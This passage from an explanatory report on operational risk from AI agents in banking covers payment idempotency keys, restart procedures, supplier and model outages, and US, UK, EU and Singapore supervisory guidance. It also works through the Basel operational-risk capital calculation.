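Some common ways of making keys can let a duplicate payment through or block a real one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period. The key changes if the agent retries in the next period or changes "Invoice 881" to "Inv. 881" in the payment's description. Two real but identical payments could also get the same key, so the service would block the second.

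It is safer for ordinary software to create the key from the supplier, invoice number and instalment before the agent's first attempt. The software should store the key with the invoice, where restoring the agent can't change it. On a retry, it should use the stored key in place of any key the agent supplies, which is close to what Li recommends. The payment system should also record each approval as used, because a restored agent may still hold an approval it has already used.

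Services keep keys for a limited time. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) checks for duplicates over the previous 24 hours by default. If a process sends a payment at 6 p.m. on Friday, stops, and restarts at 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours have passed and the service may accept the same key again. A firm should find out how long its bank keeps keys, and assume that any payment older than that has no protection against duplication.

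Some services don't require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout system that requires keys for ordinary web requests but makes them optional when an AI agent uses it as a tool. The study's formal model shows that repeating a request without a key can repeat both the payment and the order. A firm can avoid this by setting its software to block any payment without a key.

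### Finding the true position

Before restarting any process, the firm has to know what it owns and owes. It should begin with the last balance it reconciled before the fault, then apply every later transaction that an outside record confirms.

Suppose a desk held 100,000 shares at its last reconciliation. According to the exchange, it has since bought 50,000 and sold 10,000, so it should have 140,000. The ledger shows 130,000 because the fault lost a purchase of 10,000. The custodian still shows 100,000 because none of the new trades has settled. At $50 a share, hedging the ledger's figure would leave $500,000 of shares unhedged, and hedging the custodian's figure would leave $2 million unhedged.

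Knight had trouble at this stage because one account collected unmatched trades from several sources. Giving each automated process its own account makes it easier to see which positions a fault created.

The firm then corrects its ledger with compensating entries. If it has paid a supplier $20,000 twice and recorded only one payment, it reduces cash by $20,000 and records that the supplier owes the money back. Each correction should include the original transaction's reference so that a later reviewer can see both.

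A compensating entry changes only the firm's own records. The firm still has to ask the supplier to return the money, and it has to trade at the current price to remove an unwanted share position. The firm shouldn't let the failed agent make these corrections, since it may repeat the mistake. Staff also need to record any work they do by hand during the stop. If a clerk paid an urgent invoice by phone and nobody updated the invoice record, the restarted process will pay it again.

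### The order of restart

The parts of the system should restart in an order that lets each one rely on correct information from the ones before it:

1. Price feeds, bank statements and exchange records
2. The ledger and the record of positions, once they match those outside records
3. Hard limits, monitors and the emergency stop, each of which staff test
4. Hedging and margin payments
5. Settlement and supplier payments, with low caps
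6. New quotes and other work that adds risk

If the stop lasts for hours, people have to hedge and make margin payments by hand from the outside records, without waiting for the first three steps. The firm should also cancel old orders and quotes instead of sending them, because prices have changed since the software created them.

Data from the repair can cause another loss. SEC records show that Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend in October 2011 using test data. One desk left the test data in place, and on Monday morning its software used that data to quote prices, costing Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery list, but it didn't consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders, as the router did less than a year later.

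The backlog is another danger. Suppose a process normally receives 5,000 items an hour and can handle 6,000. A ten-hour stop leaves 50,000 items waiting, and clearing them with the spare capacity of 1,000 an hour takes 50 hours. Legitimate payments may also reach their hourly cap, so managers will want to raise it when the firm has least reason to trust the process. It is safer to release overdue payments one type at a time and check each group against the bank's records before starting the next.

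### AI agents that arrive through a bank's main supplier

A firm can use the steps above to recover from its own mistakes, but it may be unable to restart a system that a supplier runs. Many smaller banks rent their core banking system, the software that holds customers' accounts, and are now getting AI agents through the same suppliers.

One of those companies is FIS, which developed its money-laundering agent with help from Anthropic. FIS (2026) announced in October that any US bank could buy it. The agent runs in FIS's private cloud on Anthropic's Claude models and connects to two of FIS's core systems, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). The agent only makes recommendations, and an analyst must confirm that each case can close. If it failed, analysts could continue by hand, provided the bank still employed enough of them. A bank that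 had cut its team from 50 analysts to 10 because of projected time savings would soon fall behind.

Fiserv, a competitor, launched agentOS in May with OpenAI and Amazon Web Services as partners (Fiserv, 2026). Banks can use the platform to run agents for work such as reconciliation and regulatory reporting. Six financial institutions were helping to develop it, two of which were testing agents, and Fiserv expected a wide release by August.

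A bank that buys such an agent may depend on an AI company with which it has no contract. EIN Presswire's *A Catastrophic Gap Has Been Identified* (2026) says that Fiserv serves about 6,000 institutions and its smaller clients lack the bargaining power to demand their own terms for AI. The press release promotes a report and gives no evidence from actual contracts. The concern is still plausible, because a small bank is a minor customer of its core supplier and matters even less to the AI company behind that supplier.

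### Three outages

Three recent supplier failures affected different parts of the system. On 31 January 2023, criminals attacked ION, whose software processes trades in futures and other cleared derivatives. The attack affected 42 clients, and some brokers went back to processing trades by hand. Markets stayed open, so new trades kept adding to the backlog. Some brokers couldn't report accurate positions on time, and the US derivatives regulator delayed its weekly report on traders' positions by about three weeks.

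On 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS disrupted many companies for most of a day, including Lloyds Bank, the payment app Venmo and the crypto exchange Coinbase. Two automated programs that maintained internet addresses had interfered with each other and left the address record for a database service empty. The automation couldn't repair the record, so engineers fixed it by hand. Firms that had never bought the database service directly still lost systems that depended on it.

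On the night of 27 November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading at CME, the largest US futures exchange, for more than ten hours. CME had a backup site but didn't switch to it because it initially expected a short outage. Banks that used CME futures as hedges could do little, since buying similar contracts elsewhere can be expensive or impossible at night. The best protection was a position small enough to hold without a hedge until morning.

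### A model withdrawn in one evening

AI suppliers can also withdraw a working model. At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to block all foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer. The company explained in Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

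Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days later, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Customers who used it through AWS, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations.

The withdrawal came three days after the models' launch, so few banks could have moved important work to them. The same order would do far more damage to a bank whose exceptions the model had handled for a year. The order also came without notice at the start of a weekend, which would be bad timing for almost any bank.

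The model also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that redirects certain cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The company warned that the filter could also catch harmless programming tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that one group, BridgeMind, measured a drop in the model's debugging score from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody has independently verified this. Payment work may rarely trigger such a filter, but an agent that repairs code could. The bank's software should treat the notice as a change of model and hold the task until a person decides whether the older model may do it.

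### Testing the usual remedies

A **second model** is the most obvious protection. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from outages at a cloud provider they share, the bank loses both for more than four hours a year. The choice of second model depends on which failure the bank expects. Opus 4.8 would have covered the June withdrawal, but it wouldn't help if Anthropic's whole service went down.

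The second model has to pass the same tests as the first, with the same instructions and tools. A bank can keep those test results current by giving the second model a small share of live work every night. The second model shouldn't rely on the first model's notes to take over a half-finished payment, because the notes may not show whether the payment went out. The bank should check that in its own records and keep the original transaction key.

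**Manual working** is realistic only for the most urgent items. At six minutes each, 50,000 items would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people for an eight-hour night. If only 400 items can't wait until morning, five people can process them. The bank needs to know in advance which items are urgent. Every evening it can save a list of payments due, with account details and contacts, somewhere that doesn't depend on the main supplier. It should test this on a real night by giving staff only that list and the back-up connection to the bank.

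**Exit plans** set out how a firm would move to another supplier. They help when a supplier raises its prices, announces that it will retire a product or slowly runs out of money. They are almost useless in the first days of a sudden failure, because choosing, connecting and testing a replacement takes months. Replacing a core banking system is harder still. In an announcement about its work with OpenAI, Fiserv (2026) calls these conversions "inherently complex" and hopes that AI will shorten them.

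A bank that can't easily leave its core supplier can still ask for a way to turn off the AI agent without shutting down the account systems. It should also ask which model the agent uses, what will replace that model if it becomes unavailable, and how much notice the supplier will give. If the supplier refuses, the bank can limit the agent to work that its own staff could take over the same evening. The bank can test this by disabling the agent at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, without warning the night team, and checking which deadlines it misses by Monday.

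## Who is accountable, what supervisors require, and what capital covers

If an AI agent sells a client's bonds by mistake, the bank is responsible, even when one company built the agent and another supplied its language model. The bank usually can't recover much of the loss from its suppliers. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, reports that suppliers' contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. A bank that pays $500,000 a year for an agent could recover at most 1% of a $50 million loss under such a contract.

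Responsibility inside the bank is often less clear. The manager of the payments team, the engineers who connected the agent and the staff who approved its model can each believe somebody else was checking the agent. Supervisors in different countries vary in whether they expect a named person to answer for the agent and how much proof they want that it is under control.

### The American guidance and its footnote

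On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. These regulators are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, also replaces a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

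SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition includes value at risk and option-pricing formulas, but excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The guidance therefore doesn't cover much of the older back-office software, such as a rule that matches trades.

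For a model that the guidance covers, good practice includes validating it, normally before first use, and regularly comparing its output with what happened. Banks should also look for assumptions or data that several models share, since one error could affect them all. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and influential enough to get the model changed.

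The guidance isn't binding, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk breaks the law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The OCC and FDIC adopted a formal definition of that phrase in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*.

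SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, banks should use their own risk management and governance to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. A bank that runs an agent therefore still needs controls, but each bank decides which ones are suitable.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that regulators planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and on banks' use of AI, including agents. The request was still only a plan in May, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), and in mid-June. It seems not to have been published by November.

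The FDIC has published a separate request on how it examines banks' IT. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC mentions agentic AI in the request and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from controlled experiments. That question matters for agents, but the request is mainly about cybersecurity and doesn't replace the one on model risk.

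### One process, partly covered

Suppose a client owes a bank $9 million and must keep collateral worth at least 105% of the loan, or $9.45 million. The client has posted 100,000 rarely traded bonds. The bank's statistical model correctly prices them at $94 each, so the collateral is worth $9.4 million and the client is $50,000 short. The client emails that the money will arrive at noon. An AI agent misreads the email as a refusal and sells 20,000 bonds. Because there are few buyers, it gets only $90 each, and the sale loses $80,000.

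| Step | What carries it out | Covered by SR 26-2? |
|---|---|---|
| Price the bonds at $94 | Statistical model | Yes |
| Calculate the $50,000 shortfall | Simple arithmetic | No |
| Read the email and decide to sell | AI agent | No |
| Block any sale above $2 million | Fixed rule | No |

Even a perfect validation record for the model would not have prevented the $80,000 loss, because the mistake happened two steps later. The $2 million cap didn't stop the sale either, which was worth only $1.88 million at the model's price.

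The boundary is less clear than the table suggests. SR 26-2 warns that even an accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it, and recommends extra analysis before a bank extends a model to a new purpose. If the validators approved this model for daily reports, the bank should ask whether its prices are good enough to justify a forced sale at night. The guidance covers that question, but not whether the agent can understand an email. A bank can avoid this split by making one manager responsible for the whole process and testing it from the first price to the final sale.

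### What American examiners look for

Examiners were asking about agents before they had a written framework for them. In June 2026 they asked about suppliers, human oversight and "kill switches", according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, which relies on unnamed sources. By October they were also asking how banks keep agents within their authority, track their decisions and shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

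On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these questions, *Super Intelligence* (2026). It covers 16 topics, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The title refers to ordinary AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC took the term from a recent executive order and prepared the framework with the help of AI.

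The OCC ranks uses of AI by their possible consequences rather than by how advanced the technology is. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) cites the OCC's example of a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC's four illustrative tiers range from Tier 4, for tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data, to Tier 1, for uses that combine significant autonomy with a possible effect on customers or finances, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The agent that sold the bonds would probably be in Tier 1. The OCC doesn't assign fixed controls to any tier.

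A bank may also set an agent's limits in testable terms, such as "may sell up to $500,000 of bonds after two independent prices agree" instead of the vague "handles margin calls." Mayer Brown reports that the OCC may treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. If the bonds had fallen to $80 the next morning, the agent's sale would have benefited the bank, but the agent would still have sold them without a valid reason.

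A bank might need records good enough to reconstruct what an agent did, and a way to suspend the agent or reverse a harmful action, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes after a model update. It also reports that examiners may consider whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to step in. An approval button is weak evidence of that, because people approved many bad actions in the experiments on human review.

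The framework is no more binding than SR 26-2. The OCC has told banks that the framework sets no expectations and that they needn't use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Law firms, which have an interest in selling such advice, still advise banks to study it. The advice is sensible because a bank benefits from knowing what its examiner may ask. The framework applies only to institutions that the OCC supervises, which excludes many state-chartered banks.

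### How other regulators treat the same agent

The table compares the main rules and guidance for an agent that reconciles accounts, pays suppliers or manages collateral.

| Rule or document | Does it bind? | Does it reach the agent? | What the firm needs to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | No | No, only statistical models that the agent relies on | Validation, monitoring and a list of models |
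| OCC framework (US) | No | Yes, at banks under the OCC | Testable limits, a named owner, records and a working stop |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report (US brokers) | No, but the rules it interprets do | Yes | Supervision of the agent and a record of its actions |
| Model-risk principles (UK) | Not as law, but supervisors expect large banks to follow them | Often | Independent validation, a risk rating and a responsible executive |
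| Senior-manager regime (UK) | Yes | Yes, through the executive in charge | Reasonable steps to prevent failures |
| Mills Review (UK) | No | Yes, as a subject for future policy | Nothing yet |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act, DORA (EU) | Yes | Yes, as part of the firm's IT | Tests, incident reports, a supplier register and exit plans |
| AI Act (EU) | Yes, but its high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Rarely | Logs, monitoring and human oversight for high-risk uses |
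| AI risk guidelines (Singapore, as proposed) | No, but poor compliance can count against a firm | Yes | A list of AI uses, a risk rating for each, and controls to match |

A December 2025 report by FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, warns of AI agents that act without human approval, exceed their intended authority or take decisions that are hard to trace. It suggests that brokers restrict what agents can do, track their actions and decide where a person should be involved. The report creates no new duties, but a broker's existing duties to supervise its business and keep records apply whatever technology it uses. The pre-trade control rule that Knight Capital broke also applies if the agent sends orders to a market.

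Britain's model-risk principles have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital. The principles define a model more broadly than the American definition does because they include qualitative outputs, so a language model that sorts payment exceptions into types could count. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects these banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions. In London, most of the bond process in the example could fall under this one set of principles.

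Britain also goes furthest in holding named executives responsible. Under its senior-manager regime, each top executive has a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can punish executives who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a failure in their area. In 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new IT system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. He had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance from its main IT supplier that the supplier was ready. An executive who accepts a supplier's word that an AI agent is safe could face the same criticism, although the TSB case didn't involve AI.

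Making a named executive accountable has limits. An error alone doesn't prove a breach, because the regulator has to show that the executive's precautions were inadequate. Nobody yet knows what precautions would be reasonable for an agent that passed its tests and then failed. Naming an executive also does little if that person has no time for the job. A manager whose only job was to oversee 100 agents would have less than half an hour a week for each.

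The FCA published the Mills Review in June 2026. According to Banking Dive, the review concludes that as AI moves from recommending to acting, the risk shifts from harm within one firm to harm across the financial system. The FCA plans to adapt its framework and build AI agents for its own supervision. Banking Dive also cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. "Autonomy" could include an agent that only looks up records unprompted, so these figures may not contradict the cautious practice that large banks describe.

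DORA has applied to financial firms across the European Union since January 2025, and it makes a firm's board ultimately responsible for IT risk. After a major incident, the firm must send its supervisor a first report within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. DORA covers an agent that stops working more clearly than one that works normally but makes a bad decision. A false journal entry arguably damages the integrity of the firm's data, which DORA protects, but a firm might dispute that a mistaken judgement is an IT incident.

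DORA also gives European authorities direct oversight of critical suppliers. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on it, but a bank that uses their models through one of these cloud companies gets some indirect protection.

US regulators are loosening their rules on suppliers. In September 2026, they proposed guidance that would let banks match their checks on each supplier to the risk it poses. A bank wouldn't face supervisory action solely for not following the guidance, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. The proposal was still open in mid-November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). But regulators also issued a joint statement on the companies that run small banks'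 core systems. Mondaq reports that the statement covers how transparent these suppliers are and what their contracts contain, and identifies possible grounds for enforcement against them. This could help small banks that lack the bargaining power to demand information about a supplier's agents.

The EU's AI Act hardly affects the back office. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which in finance are mainly assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. An agent that only records a borrower's repayments generally doesn't count as high-risk. For high-risk uses in finance, the duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027.

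The guidelines that Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, proposed in November 2025 fit back-office agents better. They would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover AI agents. A firm would rate each use of AI on its possible impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it, then choose controls to match. The guidelines wouldn't be law, but MAS could consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's overall risk.

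### What capital covers

Banks also have to hold capital against operational losses. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The Basel Committee's standard sets the minimum for operational risk:

capital charge = business indicator component × loss multiplier

The business indicator measures a bank's size, based mainly on its income from lending, fees and trading over three years. The business indicator component is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. For a bank with an indicator of €2 billion, the component is €120 million plus €150 million, or €270 million.

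The multiplier compares the bank's past losses with that component:

loss multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average annual loss ÷ component)^0.8)

The average covers ten years. If the bank's losses average €18 million a year, 15 times that is €270 million, the same as the component. The fraction is then 1, so the multiplier is ln(e), which is also 1.

Now suppose an unattended process loses €460 million in one night, the same number as Knight Capital's loss in dollars. Total losses over ten years rise from €180 million to €640 million.

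| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the loss, multiplier fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | €18m | €64m | €64m |
| 15 × average | €270m | €960m | not used |
| Multiplier | 1 | about 1.5 | 1 |
| Capital charge | €270m | €405m | €270m |

The loss is €190 million more than the whole charge. The bank can use its other capital to absorb the rest, but it then has €460 million less capital (before tax) and has to hold €135 million more, so its position against the minimum is about €595 million worse than the day before. The example ignores that the loss can also count as an operating expense in the business indicator, which could add at most about €23 million to the component.

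Because the multiplier is based on past losses, automation can lower the charge while increasing the risk of a disaster. Suppose the bank replaces clerks with an agent and its routine losses fall from €18 million to €8 million a year. After ten years the multiplier would be about 0.81 and the charge €218 million. The charge falls when the bank makes fewer small errors, but it doesn't reflect a rare fault that could cost €460 million until that fault happens. A near miss like Citigroup's $81 trillion credit would add nothing to the average, because it caused no loss.

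National regulators can fix the multiplier at 1. The EU did so in rules that took effect in January 2025, and Britain plans to do the same in January 2027. The standard also normally sets the multiplier at 1 for banks with an indicator of €1 billion or less. American regulators asked for comments on new capital proposals in March 2026, according to the OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026). A 2023 American proposal would have stopped the multiplier from falling below 1, so a bank could not have reduced its charge below the component by making fewer routine errors.

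A fixed multiplier is defensible, since a bank may have closed the business that caused an old loss. But it gives two banks of the same size the same basic charge, even if one has hard limits on its agents and the other has none. Supervisors can add a requirement for an individual bank, but to act in time they must recognise the weakness before it causes a loss.

A bank may also have lent out its capital or invested it in bonds, so even a bank with plenty of capital can lack the cash to meet a large margin call at 3 a.m. Insurance may not make up the shortfall. The American Banker article reports that since January, US insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so a mistaken payment would usually need a different policy anyway. A bank should check whether its crime and professional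 error policies cover mistaken payments made by its own agent when no one has broken into its systems.

### Whether agents need new rules

American regulators have so far mostly relied on existing rules for models, suppliers and consumer protection, CNA's sources said, and the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, also argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools they can use. On this view, an unsafe payment process is unsafe whether a clerk, a script or an agent runs it, and detailed rules about agents would soon be out of date. The American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 because it saw room for responsible innovation.

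*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) notes that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while AI is changing so fast, but that banks still have to deal with the risks in the meantime.

Critics reply that a bank can't tell from a general duty what is enough. The American Banker article accepts that the old guidance was a poor fit for language models, but objects to removing it without a replacement. It points out that under the old guidance each model had a named owner and an independent validator, whereas in a chain of agents one agent's error becomes the next one's input. It asks whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes. The article also cites a finding by Galileo AI, which sells software for monitoring AI, that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within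 four hours. The figure gives little indication of how often this would happen in a bank.

The OCC's later framework partly addresses this criticism by covering owners, limits and records. But banks don't have to follow it, and examiners may have less power to insist. Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked regulators to withdraw recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks formally, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that regulators were taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and asked the FCA to explain what it expects of senior managers whose firms use AI.

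Existing duties seem sufficient to hold a bank responsible after a loss, but they do less to make it prove beforehand that it can prevent one. In the United States, no rule specific to agents requires a bank to show that it has stopped its payment agent in a drill, or that a cap outside the agent would have limited the damage. A short rule could require any agent that can move money to have a named owner, an outside cap, a tested way to stop it and a complete record. The rule wouldn't go out of date quickly, because none of these requirements depends on how the agent works. Opponents could fairly object that small banks would find it costly, and that a firm can name an owner and file a drill report without being any safer.

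Such a rule also wouldn't deal with the system-wide harm that the Mills Review describes. Banks that share a model could each comply and still sell the same bonds on the same night. Only supervisors who collect information from all of them could spot the problem in advance.
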